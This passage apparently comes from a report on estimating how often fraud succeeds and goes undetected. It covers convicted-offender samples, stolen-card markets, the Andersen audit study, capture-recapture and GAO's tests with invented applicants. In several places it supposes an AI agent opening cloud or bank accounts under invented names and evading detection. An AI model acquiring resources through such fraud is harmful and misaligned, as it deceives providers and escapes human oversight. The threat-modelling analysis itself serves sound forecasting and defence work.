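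Among boys who admitted one to three offences, 13% had a conviction for one of the five crimes by 18, compared with 73% of those who admitted 30 or more. The most active boys may have been just as good at avoiding the police as the others. If each offence carried a 4.3% risk of conviction, a boy who committed 30 would have a 73% chance of at least one conviction. For boys with one to three offences, the risk was at least that high for each offence. A sample of convicted offenders will therefore overrepresent frequent offenders even if they are no easier to catch.

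Ability seems to matter as well. Among the offenders, 68% of those who had done well at junior school escaped conviction, compared with 28% of those who had done badly. Boys who took few risks also escaped conviction more often. Both differences remained after Farrington and colleagues allowed for the number and seriousness of the boys' offences.

Evidence that some offenders are easier to catch is more open to interpretation. 29% of offenders with a convicted parent escaped conviction, compared with 61% of the others. The police may have watched known families more closely, or parents without convictions may have been better at persuading the authorities to be lenient. In a Seattle study that Farrington and colleagues review, poverty predicted a charge for property crime even after accounting for how often people said they had offended. In a Pittsburgh study they also review, 62% of the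 Black boys who admitted theft or violence had a conviction, compared with 42% of the white boys who did.

In a 1985 survey of more than 11,000 American inmates, also covered in the review, a group labelled "high-rate winners" said they had offended more often than most but had seldom been arrested. They planned more carefully, were more likely to work with partners and were less likely to use heroin. Because the survey covered only prisoners, it could not include offenders who had avoided prison altogether.

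None of the five offences in the London study was fraud, and boys who broke windows in the 1960s are a poor guide to organised criminals who steal identities online. The study is better evidence that selection happens than of how strong selection would be among fraudsters.

In an invented case, skilled fraudsters make half of all attempts and succeed in 50% of them, while unskilled fraudsters make the other half and succeed in 10%, so the true success rate is 30%. Researchers collect complete and honest lists of attempts from convicted fraudsters. If unskilled fraudsters' attempts are four times as likely as skilled fraudsters' attempts to appear on the lists, the lists will show a success rate of 18%. If skilled fraudsters' attempts are four times as likely to appear, perhaps because skilled people stay in the business longer and have more chances to be arrested, the lists will show 42%.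 Recording every attempt by the people in a sample doesn't correct the error caused by sampling the wrong mix of people.

### Stolen goods on open markets

Researchers can also look for fraudsters where they trade. In the 2000s, several teams monitored public chat channels where sellers advertised stolen card numbers. The security company Symantec found asking prices between $0.50 and $12, even for cards with thousands of dollars available. Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell such valuable cards so cheaply.

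Their answer draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In such a market, buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay a price that reflects the average quality. Sellers of good products get less than their goods are worth and leave, which lowers the average quality. On the chat channels, the bad products came from "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing or sold the same card to many people.

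Herley and Florêncio treat the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every purchase. Victims of card fraud typically lost $350, so if banks stopped 90% of the fraud, a genuine card would be worth $35 on average. A buyer who pays $3.50 per card must make $7 per card to double the money, which is possible if one card in five is genuine and rippers sell the other 80%.

Criminals who deal repeatedly with trusted partners avoid this tax. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers. Gangs in the upper tier would use what they stole or trade it privately. Their activities would be "largely invisible" and probably account for most of the losses. The lower tier, on the open channels, would consist of newcomers, rippers, and people who could not turn their goods into cash. Data from the open channels would then be poor evidence of what a capable criminal can earn from a stolen card.

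The 80% is an illustration that depends heavily on its assumptions. If banks stopped 98% of the fraud instead of 90%, a genuine card would be worth $7, and the same $3.50 price would imply no rippers. Low prices are therefore consistent both with a market full of cheats and with banks that are very good at blocking stolen cards. Herley and Florêncio have other evidence of cheating. In one channel, 22% of the posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic check that every valid number passes.

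Herley and Florêncio's criticism of how others estimated the market's size doesn't depend on how many traders were rippers, who cheat other traders. Symantec saw card details offered for a total of $163 million and valued them at $5.3 billion by assuming $350 of fraud on each card. None of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a sale. If a quarter of the cards sold at the asking price and buyers obtained twice what they paid, the fraud would total $82 million.

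Asking prices can overstate sales, because an advertisement at a very high price may never attract a buyer. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* puts the total asking price of 38,253 advertised accounts at $64 million, but 345 listings, fewer than 1%, make up $38 million of that.

Later work has weakened the claim that buyers on open markets are almost certain to be cheated. On the old channels, a ripper could change nicknames and start again. But *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime* (2021) describes a seller's reputation as pivotal on underground forums, where users prefer sellers in good standing. The fake Twitter accounts in the 2013 research also show that at least some openly sold goods were real and worked, since most of those from web storefronts escaped detection.

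The most capable criminals remain hard to observe. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) notes that data from criminal markets are often censored or missing and that researchers usually must infer sales from indirect signs such as buyers' feedback. Leaked databases contain better records, but they generally come from markets that have already collapsed, often because of the leak. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) proposes a framework for identifying which underground communities matter to the wider threat, which counting advertisements does not show.

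### Why more records don't help

A forecaster might hope that a very large data set would outweigh these problems. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 why it doesn't, with a formula that *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the number of attempts and n the number recorded. The correlation between whether an attempt succeeds and whether it is recorded is ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes, which for successes and failures is √(p(1 − p)). For the provider's logs in the main example, the formula gives −0.69 × 0.67 × 0.46, or about −0.21, which is the 21-point gap between the true success rate of 30% and the apparent rate of 8.7%.

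Suppose the provider becomes a thousand times larger and faces a million attempts. It has 690,000 records instead of 690, but the error is still 21 points because the share of attempts it records and the correlation are unchanged. The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes random sampling, shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.07, so a forecaster who relies on it becomes far more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong.

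Meng also asked how large a random sample would have to be to give errors of the same typical size. For the 690,000 records, it would need only about five attempts. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling works so much better because it keeps ρ close to zero, and closer as the population grows. Nothing similar limits ρ when fraudsters and victims determine what enters the data.

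Other fields have the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points, despite attempts to correct for selection in both. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll on the 2024 US presidential election estimated Donald Trump's vote share less accurately in the states with larger samples.

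Combining sources with opposite biases does not reliably correct the bias either. If the logs and complaints in the example had no cases in common, the combined data would contain 120 successes and 644 failures, an apparent success rate of 16%. That is closer to 30% than the rate from either source alone, but only by luck. The logs affect the combined rate more because they hold more records, and a different mix of records would change the result.

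### What bounds remain

A forecaster who knows the total number of attempts can consider every possible outcome for the unseen ones. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) does this by filling in the missing values with the lowest and then the highest they could take. The logs in the example omit 310 of the 1,000 attempts, so the success rate would be 6% if all of these failed and 37% if they all succeeded. The complaints omit 926 attempts, which widens the range to between 6% and 99%.

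A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones to some degree. This is risky for fraud because most of the attempts missing from the logs are successes. Assuming that the success rate among unseen attempts was within 20 points of the rate in the logs would lower the upper bound to 15%, half the true rate, when in fact 77% of the unseen attempts succeeded.

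Forecasters rarely know the total number of attempts, so a limit on the recording ratio is more useful. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that assumes no case is more than γ times as likely to enter the data as any other. For successes and failures, the method sets bounds by dividing and multiplying the apparent odds of success by γ, then converting the results back into rates. Miratrix and colleagues get tighter bounds on test scores by assuming that the scores follow a symmetrical or otherwise regular distribution, but they note that plausible assumptions of this kind are less common for yes-or-no outcomes, which include whether a fraud succeeded.

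| Assumption about the ratio r_S / r_F | True rate implied by logs | True rate implied by complaints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Below one for logs, above one for complaints | At least 8.7% | At most 81% |
| Within a factor of 3 of one | 3% to 22% | 59% to 93% |
| Within a factor of 10 of one | 0.9% to 49% | 30% to 98% |

Without an assumption about the ratio, the data are consistent with any success rate. Knowing only whether the ratio is above or below 1 rules out some rates. Assuming it is within a factor of three of 1 gives much narrower ranges, but both exclude the true rate of 30% because the actual ratios in the example, 0.22 and 10, are further from 1 than that.

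A forecaster with only the logs could not notice this mistake, but one who also had the complaints would see that the two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. At a factor of ten, the ranges do overlap, between 30% and 49%. The comparison works only if the logs and complaints describe the same population of attempts. A bank's logs of false applications and the public's complaints about online shopping could disagree simply because the two frauds succeed at different rates.

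## Estimating fraud that nobody has noticed

The provider in the earlier example discovered 60 successful frauds and logged 630 blocked attempts. It could correct its apparent success rate if it knew that it discovers 20% of the successes and logs 90% of the failures. Dividing 60 by 0.2 gives 300 successes, and dividing 630 by 0.9 gives 700 failures, so the success rate is 30%. But this estimate depends heavily on the 20% figure. If the provider believed it discovered a third of the successes, its estimate would be 20%, and if it believed it discovered a tenth, 46%.

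The detection likelihood is the share of frauds that are detected. Researchers can't find it by counting records or surveying victims, because both leave out frauds that nobody has noticed. They have instead used random audits, statistical models, sudden changes in scrutiny and overlaps between lists. All of these methods need an assumption about the unseen cases.

### A sudden increase in scrutiny

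Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the United States, and in 2001 it audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies. One of them was Enron, whose accounting scandal broke late that year and soon led to the collapse of both companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything their predecessor had missed. Journalists and investors also examined these companies more closely.

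Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. They start from the definition of a conditional probability:

share of firms committing fraud = share of firms committing fraud and caught / detection likelihood

The top of the fraction is known, and two assumptions supply the bottom. One is that before the scandal, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other firms. The other is that afterwards, somebody caught every fraud among Andersen's former clients. The rate of fraud revealed at those clients is then the true rate for all firms, so

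detection likelihood = rate revealed at other firms / rate revealed at Andersen's former clients

For example, if 9% of the former clients and 3% of other firms were found to have committed fraud, the detection likelihood would be one-third.

The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other firms. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny can't have deterred anyone from starting it. They used four measures of misconduct, one of them from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

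| Measure | Cases | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors revealed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

For their best estimate, Dyck and colleagues pooled the top two measures, because new auditors were most likely to uncover these kinds of misconduct. This gave a detection likelihood of 0.33 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large public firms were committing a securities fraud (roughly, misleading investors) that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives their main result, that about 10% of these firms commit securities fraud in a given year (interval 7% to 14%).

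The 10% therefore combines a count of lawsuits with a detection likelihood estimated from other kinds of cases. Using the likelihood for lawsuits, 0.47, would give about 7%. Dyck and colleagues have a reasonable argument for using the lower likelihood. Some lawsuits concern matters, such as undisclosed price fixing, that a new auditor would have trouble finding however hard it looked.

They call their result a lower bound on fraud because the closer scrutiny probably missed some. If it exposed only three-quarters of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the detection likelihood would be 0.25 instead of 0.33, and 14% of firms would be committing fraud. About a quarter of the clients kept their old audit partner, who moved with them to the new audit firm and may have been reluctant to expose old problems. Other firms also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, so their fraud was probably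 easier to catch, which also makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low.

The bound would fail if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other firms to begin with. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the detection likelihood would be 0.5 and the share of firms committing fraud about 7%. Dyck and colleagues checked for this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and none showed more misconduct among Andersen's clients. After 2003, when the extra attention had faded, the former clients were no more likely than other firms to be caught. These checks are reassuring, but they rely on known cases and warning signs in published accounts, so they could miss a difference in well-hidden fraud.

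The securities cases are also allegations that firms settled without a verdict. If people were more willing to accuse an innocent firm because Andersen had once audited it, the method would count the extra accusations as evidence of hidden fraud at other firms.

The 0.33 applies to companies with auditors, shareholders and journalists watching them, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for false accounts at a cloud provider. Even among public companies, the detection likelihood for shareholder lawsuits ranged from 0.47 at large firms to 0.29 at smaller ones.

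A provider could, however, copy the design by thoroughly re-checking every account opened in a few randomly chosen weeks and comparing the frauds it found with those it had found among accounts from other weeks. The 2013 search for fake Twitter accounts instead started from accounts that known merchants had sold, so it was good at finding similar accounts but gave less evidence about accounts from other sellers.

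### Estimating fraud and detection together

Sudden changes in scrutiny are rare, so economists have also tried to separate fraud from detection with a statistical model. Let p be the chance that a firm commits fraud and d the chance that somebody catches a firm that does. The data show only their product, p × d, because a firm with no recorded fraud may be honest or may have escaped notice.

Dale Poirier showed in 1980 that two linked probit equations can in principle recover both the probability that a firm cheats (p) and the probability that a cheating firm gets caught (d). Each equation must include some characteristic that the other leaves out. For example, a firm's financial troubles might affect only whether it cheats, and the number of local inspectors might affect only whether it gets caught. Around 1990, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a similar approach, which he called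 detection-controlled estimation, and applied it to tax evasion, among other things. Each detected violation contributes p × d to the calculation, and every other case contributes 1 − p × d. The estimates are the values of p and d that make the observed detections most likely.

A small invented example shows how much the mathematical form matters. Suppose regulators catch the following shares of firms:

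| | Light scrutiny | Close scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk firms | 3% | 6% |
| High-risk firms | 6% | 12% |

Perhaps 10% of low-risk firms and 20% of high-risk firms commit fraud, and regulators catch 30% of it under light scrutiny and 60% under close scrutiny. The rates of detected fraud would be the same if 15% and 30% of firms committed fraud and regulators caught 20% and 40% of it. The data therefore show that high-risk firms commit fraud twice as often and that close scrutiny catches twice as much, but not how much fraud there is. To estimate that, researchers must assume the shape of the curve that links characteristics to probabilities, or make another assumption, such as that close scrutiny catches all fraud.

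Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct*, tested what happens when the assumed shape is wrong. They simulated 2,000 observations from a probit model that Wang (2013) had used for securities fraud, and the model estimated the chance of cheating accurately. When they made the true probabilities follow a wave-like curve instead, the same model's estimates were badly wrong. Their own method did better on the second data set, but they had given it the correct detection probabilities, which a real investigator wouldn't have.

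Similar models have produced very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite one that put fraud among newly listed companies at 10% to 15%, and another, by Zakolyukina (2018), that estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and that the likelihood of detection was 0.06. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of misconduct. But a forecaster who used 0.06 would infer more than five times as much hidden fraud from the same caught cases as one who used 0.33.

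### Stating the assumption about detection openly

Hahn and colleagues prefer to choose the detection probabilities themselves and show how the results depend on them. Their Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with data. The data can give a precise estimate of the share of firms that get caught, but they rule out only detection probabilities so low that more than 100% of firms would have to be cheating. Without further assumptions, the true rate of cheating could be anything from the share caught to 100%.

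Hahn and colleagues applied the method to 25,889 yearly records from 6,641 profitable American firms between 2004 and 2010. SEC enforcement releases covered 0.5% of the records. They assumed that the SEC discovers 30% of misconduct on average. They also assumed that discovery was about six times as likely for the firms with the most press coverage as for those with none, and about twice as likely in industries where whistleblowers can earn a reward. They tried eight combinations of assumptions and estimated that at most 15% of firms engaged in misconduct under any of them.

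Dividing the caught rate of 0.5% by the average detection probability of 30% gives a true rate of 1.7%. The model can give a much higher figure, partly because it divides separately for each kind of firm. Suppose regulators detect 55% of the misconduct in half of all firms and 5% in the other half, and the caught rate is 0.5% in both halves. The true rates are then 0.9% and 10%, an average of about 5.5%, even though the average detection probability is still 30%. For the same reason, a provider that detects most fraud committed with stolen cards but hardly any committed by invented customers can't correct its total with one average detection probability.

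The upper figure of 15% looks consistent with the Andersen study, and Hahn and colleagues note that an early version of that study gave a range of about 5% to 15%. This is weak confirmation, because they assumed a 30% chance of detection, close to the 33% that Dyck and colleagues estimated. Hahn and colleagues say that studies with similar assumptions about detection should be expected to reach similar conclusions. Halving every detection probability would double the estimated fraud, except where the estimate reached the model's upper limit.

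### Treating unconfirmed cases as unknown

Positive-unlabelled learning is a related approach from machine learning. The confirmed frauds are the "positives", and all other cases are "unlabelled" because they may be honest or may be undetected frauds. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 550 firms in the Greek energy market. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37 of them. For the rest, either nobody had inspected the firm or an inspection had found nothing.

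The model estimates each firm's chance of fraud, p, from its trading, its alerts on an electronic monitoring system and its links to other firms. It then assumes

chance of a confirmed fraud = (1 − η) × p

where η is the non-detection rate, the share of fraudulent firms that inspectors have not confirmed. The estimate of η averaged 0.137, with a 90% interval from 0.029 to 0.277. That implies five or six undetected frauds alongside the 37 known ones.

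This figure depends on the assumption that η is the same for every fraudulent firm, so that the confirmed frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Suppose 20 firms look so suspicious that they are almost certainly fraudulent, and inspectors have confirmed 17 of them. The model would estimate that inspectors miss 15% of frauds and apply this rate to firms that look less suspicious. If inspectors had confirmed 30 frauds among those firms, it would estimate that about 35 existed. But inspectors usually focus on suspicious firms, so the true number among the less suspicious ones could be 100, and the model would count the other 65 or so as honest.

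*Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) uses the same assumption and calls it "rather strong". Bourazas and colleagues tested the assumption's effect on simulated data in which 45 of 400 firms were fraudulent and 15 of the frauds were hidden.

| | Non-detection rate | Hidden frauds |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.333 | 15 |
| Average estimate, frauds hidden at random | 0.187 | 7.0 |
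| Average estimate, least suspicious frauds hidden first | 0.130 | 4.5 |

The model found fewer than half of the hidden frauds even when its assumption was true. It depends on having some firms whose fraud is nearly certain, and the simulation had too few of them. When the least suspicious frauds were hidden first, the estimate fell further, and intervals meant to contain the true non-detection rate 80% of the time did so only 2% of the time. The estimate of 0.137 for the Greek firms is close to the 0.130 in the bottom row, so inspectors could plausibly have missed a third of the frauds there too.

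The low figure reflects the Greek data as well as the researchers' starting assumptions. Officials had said that inspectors catch more fraud than they miss, so before looking at the data the researchers gave only a 5% probability to a non-detection rate above one-half, and the average rate they expected was about 0.24. The Greek data lowered the estimate from there. In simulations that began from the same assumptions, the simulated data also lowered the estimate, even though the true rate was higher than 0.24.

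The model was more useful for deciding which firms to inspect. Of the six unconfirmed firms it ranked highest, the tax authority had already independently reinspected two and found violations at both. A wrong value of η need not change the ranking, because it scales every firm's score by the same factor. But the authority had chosen all 550 firms as priorities for inspection, so the estimate doesn't cover firms that had never attracted its attention.

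### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works on two lists of fraudulent websites. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ sites, with m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose list A has 400 sites, list B has 300, and 120 sites are on both. List A then includes 40% of the sites on list B. If it also includes 40% of all sites, the total is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000. The two lists have 580 different sites between them, so 420 are on neither. A smaller overlap would imply more unseen sites, as *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) explains in its discussion of using the method to count victims of modern slavery.

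This reasoning requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a site on list A is as likely as any other to be on list B. Lists of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords or card details) are often not independent. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) collected 2.3 million phishing addresses from several blocklists, including one run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that gathers addresses from many sources. Two such lists may contain the same site because both copied it from a third.

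In the following example there are always 1,000 sites, but the lists come about in different ways.

| How the lists were made | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Same searches, plus a shared feed of 200 sites | 520 | 440 | 296 | 773 |
| A mostly covers fake banks, B mostly fake crypto exchanges | 400 | 300 | 80 | 1,500 |

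In the middle row, all 200 sites from the shared feed appear on both lists. Another 96 are on both because A and B found them separately. The two lists now contain 664 different sites, more than before, but because they share a source, the formula underestimates how many remain unseen, giving 109 when the real number is 336.

The bottom row has the opposite error, an overestimate. Half the sites imitate banks and half imitate cryptocurrency exchanges. List A finds 60% of the fake banks and 20% of the fake exchanges, while list B finds 10% and 50%. The lists therefore share few sites, and the formula gives a higher estimate of unseen sites when the overlap is smaller.

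Someone who has only the two lists can't tell which row applies. Researchers in the 1990s had the same problem when they estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), they treated their result as a lower bound because pages that one engine had found were more likely to be in another. With a third list, researchers can estimate how much two lists depend on each other, but they must still assume something about the sites missing from all three.

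*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists three requirements for the standard formula besides independence: the population must not change between the two samples, every member must have the same chance of capture, and researchers must match records without error. Phishing sites make all three hard to meet. If many sites disappear before the second list is compiled, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Some sites avoid security companies by opening only for their intended victims. If such sites could never appear on either list, adding 200 of them to the example would leave the estimate at 1,000.

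Matching is hard because one scam may use many web addresses. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology* treats reports as one attack if they name the same host and target within seven days of each other, and has further rules for more complicated cases. In the year to April 2025, the Center reduced 3.9 million reports to just under 2 million attacks. Missing some matches raises the estimate. If researchers recognised only 90 of the 120 shared sites in the example, they would estimate a total of 1,333.

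*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to two phishing reports covering 80 days. Because phishing web addresses change, it grouped attempts that behaved alike into scams and also counted blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. The reports included about 40% of the scams but 80% of the address blocks. Several scams can use the same block, and reporting any one of them reveals it. Whether most phishing goes unseen therefore depends on whether scams or blocks are counted. If the reports shared sources, their true coverage was probably lower. The study also counted scams whether or not anyone fell for them, so it doesn't measure how often phishing succeeds.

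### Random audits

The most direct way to look for unnoticed fraud is to choose cases at random and examine them thoroughly. Random selection keeps auditors from looking only where something already seems wrong. The share of sampled cases in which they find fraud is an estimate of the share they would find if they examined every case the same way.

The US Internal Revenue Service uses random audits of individual tax returns to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe for a year and what they pay voluntarily and on time. For 2022 it projected a gap of $696 billion, of which $539 billion came from people reporting too little tax on their returns. Both figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the larger one also includes tax that people admit they owe but haven't paid.

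Auditors also miss some unreported income. An audit of a self-employed builder's accounts, for example, may not reveal a cash payment that the builder left out. Income is easier to check when somebody else reports it. According to the IRS, people fail to report only about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

The IRS has used Feinstein's detection-controlled estimation, which compares examiners, to allow for what auditors miss. Suppose two examiners receive similar returns, and one finds underreporting in 20% of them and the other in 30%. If the better examiner finds every case, the true rate is 30% and the other examiner misses a third of the cases. But if the better examiner finds only three-quarters of the cases, the true rate is 40%. Comparing the examiners can't establish which rate is right. The method has the same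 weakness as the Andersen study, which assumed that all fraud at the most closely watched firms had been detected.

A cloud provider could run its own random audit. Suppose it has 100,000 accounts, re-checks 1,000 at random and finds 10 fraudulent. It would estimate 1,000 fraudulent accounts in all, with a 95% interval from roughly 500 to 1,800. If it had also blocked 9,000 fraudulent applications over the period when those accounts were opened, the success rate of fraudulent applications would be about 10%, with a range of roughly 5% to 17%.

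The provider should draw its sample from all accounts opened in that period, including those it has since closed. A sample of the accounts open today would contain too many long-lasting ones, because an account that lasts a year is twelve times as likely to be open on a given day as one that lasts a month. Forecasters could mistake the resulting count of frauds for the number that got through the initial checks.

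### Which unseen frauds each method can reach

| Method | Unseen frauds it can reach | Unseen frauds it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden scrutiny | Those that a closer look exposes | Those that survive the closer look |
| Joint models of fraud and detection | Those that follow the assumed curve | Those that follow a different pattern |
| Bayesian bounds | Any kind, if the assumed detection probability is right | Kinds that are harder to detect than assumed |
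| Positive-unlabelled learning | Those that resemble confirmed frauds | Those that resemble honest cases |
| Capture-recapture | Those that either list could have found | Those that neither list could find |
| Random audits | Those that auditors can recognise, even if nobody suspected them | Those that auditors mistake for honest cases |

All of these methods are weakest on frauds that look honest, such as an account that an AI agent holds under an invented name and pays for on time. Such an account may look nothing like the frauds the provider has confirmed, and two lists of suspicious accounts could both leave it out. A random audit could select it, since selection doesn't depend on suspicion, but would expose the fraud only if the auditor could tell an invented customer from a real one. The provider can measure the auditor's ability to do this only with accounts it already knows to be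 false, such as ones its testers have planted.

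## Tests and seized records in which every attempt is known

An auditor who plants a false account knows that it is false and can see whether anyone closes it. If the auditor also records every failed application, successes and failures are both recorded with probability one, so the apparent odds of success equal the true odds. Criminals' own books, once seized or leaked, can be nearly as complete for some of what real offenders did.

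These data sets are often tiny compared with a bank's logs. But in the earlier example, 690,000 logged attempts were about as informative as five randomly sampled ones. A complete record of twenty attempts can be better evidence, as long as they resemble the attempts a forecaster wants to predict.

### Invented applicants for health insurance

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of people who don't exist. It applied through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces for private insurance. The government pays part or all of an eligible customer's premium to the insurer, so a false applicant gets no cash, only insurance that continues from month to month. GAO's tests therefore provide rare evidence on whether false applicants can keep their coverage as well as get it.

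GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes the latest round, in which investigators invented 20 people and sought coverage for 2025. The federal marketplace initially approved 19. GAO dropped the other application when the insurance broker handling it stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one person's coverage because GAO had not sent a requested document. In September 2025, the remaining 18 still had coverage, which cost the government more than $10,000 a month, or about $560 each. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still described this work as ongoing.

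Four of the 20 had already applied in October 2024, and the marketplace had approved all four for coverage in the last two months of that year. The two rounds together are therefore not 24 independent tests. The 2024 round is also weak evidence about whether applicants can keep coverage, because the deadlines for supporting documents fell after the coverage ended.

The 20 applications for 2025 weren't a random sample, and GAO warns against generalising from them. If they had been, the 95% interval would run from 75% to almost 100% for the approval rate, and from 68% to 99% for the share still covered in September. Members of Congress had asked for a review of fraud risks in the programme, and recent indictments had alleged false applications. Auditors probably test suspect programmes more often than sound ones, which would make the success rates in their reports higher than the average across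 all programmes.

GAO ran similar tests in the marketplaces' early years. The table gives the rounds with figures for both gaining and keeping coverage.

| Coverage period | Applications | Approved | Later ended by the marketplace | Covered at last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 11 | 6 (5 reinstated) | 10 |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 11 |
| November to December 2024 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 18 |

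The 2014 round has the best evidence on renewal. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015), the marketplace automatically re-enrolled all 11 fictitious customers for the following year. It then ended coverage for six of them, saying they had not provided documents for new applications, though GAO had filed no such applications. GAO got coverage reinstated for five of the six, in some cases with larger subsidies. Reinstatement restores the old account, however, and an AI agent whose account had been permanently closed would have to start again under another name.

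The marketplace cited missing paperwork, not a suspicion that the customer didn't exist, when it ended coverage in 2014 and 2025. Even counting the 2025 cancellation as a discovered fraud, the detection rate is only 1 in 19, or about 5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval reaches 26%, so the true rate could be as high as the 20% in the earlier example.

GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016) reports that the marketplaces approved all 15 applications in the 2016 round, but three policies never took effect because the first payment didn't go through. GAO concentrated on the other 12 and kept coverage for 11 of them, which is 92% of the policies that took effect but only 73% of the applications. Payment problems stopped more applicants (three) than the later checks did (one), which matters for an AI agent that has trouble getting a bank account.

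Four of those 12 used identities that GAO had invented for the 2014 round, and the marketplaces approved them again. When the marketplaces requested documents for 11 of the 12, GAO varied its response, sending all of the documents for five, some for three and none for three. Only one applicant, for whom GAO had sent nothing, lost coverage. Federal officials said that extended deadlines could explain some of these results, so a longer test might have found more cancellations.

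### What counts as one attempt

A separate report on coverage for 2015, also titled *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016), shows how a log of blocked attempts can mislead even when every entry is correct. GAO made ten applications for private plans. Eight failed the first online identity check, but the marketplaces later approved all ten. Someone with only the system's records might count eight blocked frauds and ten successful ones, and calculate a success rate of 56%. The true rate was 100%, because the eight failed checks were part of applications that later succeeded.

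GAO made eight more applications that year for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three led to Medicaid coverage, four to a subsidised private plan and one to no coverage. The success rate is three in eight if only Medicaid counts, or seven in eight if any subsidised coverage does. The second rate is the relevant one for a fraudster who only wants to be insured. Similarly, an agent that needs computing power might not mind which company supplies it.

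The 2014 round has the opposite problem, since its count of 12 applications leaves out six further tests in which GAO investigators sought help in person to see whether the helpers would encourage applicants to misstate their income. In five of the six, the investigators couldn't get any help. Those five belong in any estimate of how often attempts of any kind fail, but not in the success rate for phone and online applications.

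The law also raises the approval rate by requiring marketplaces to grant eligibility while they resolve discrepancies between an application and government records. A bank or cloud provider can refuse to open an account until such discrepancies are resolved. The 95% approval rate for 2025 would therefore be a poor base rate for opening a bank account under an invented name, even if GAO had tested thousands of applicants. The share who keep their coverage after the deadline for submitting documents is a somewhat better guide, because by then the marketplace can act on the discrepancies it has found.

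A 95% approval rate does not mean that many customers are fictitious, because the tests don't measure how many people attempt this fraud. When GAO looked for signs of actual fraud in the enrolment data, it found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers that were each used for over a year's worth of subsidised coverage within 2023, about 0.2% of the numbers used for subsidised coverage. Identity theft or typing errors could explain these cases. The federal agency that runs the marketplace also received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024 from people who said somebody had enrolled them or changed their plan without consent. Enrolments of invented people, like those in GAO's tests, would not produce such complaints.

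### Emails to company providers and banks

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, three political scientists, have run far larger tests on the firms that supply companies and bank accounts. They studied shell companies, which have no real business of their own but can own property and hold accounts. Nobody can trace the money that passes through a shell company without knowing who controls it. International rules therefore require the firms that set up these companies to collect identity documents from their customers.

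In their first large experiment, reported in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman used 21 aliases to send more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms did not collect the identification the law required, according to BYU News' *Money laundering made easy*, an account from Nielson's university.

The success rate in such a test depends on whether firms that never answer are counted. Suppose researchers email 1,000 firms, 500 reply, and 240 of those offer a company without asking for proper identification. That is 48% of the firms that replied but 24% of the firms emailed. A forecaster who wants the success rate per attempt should use 24%. But a sender who can email thousands of firms at almost no cost loses little when firms don't reply, so the number of willing firms matters more than either percentage.

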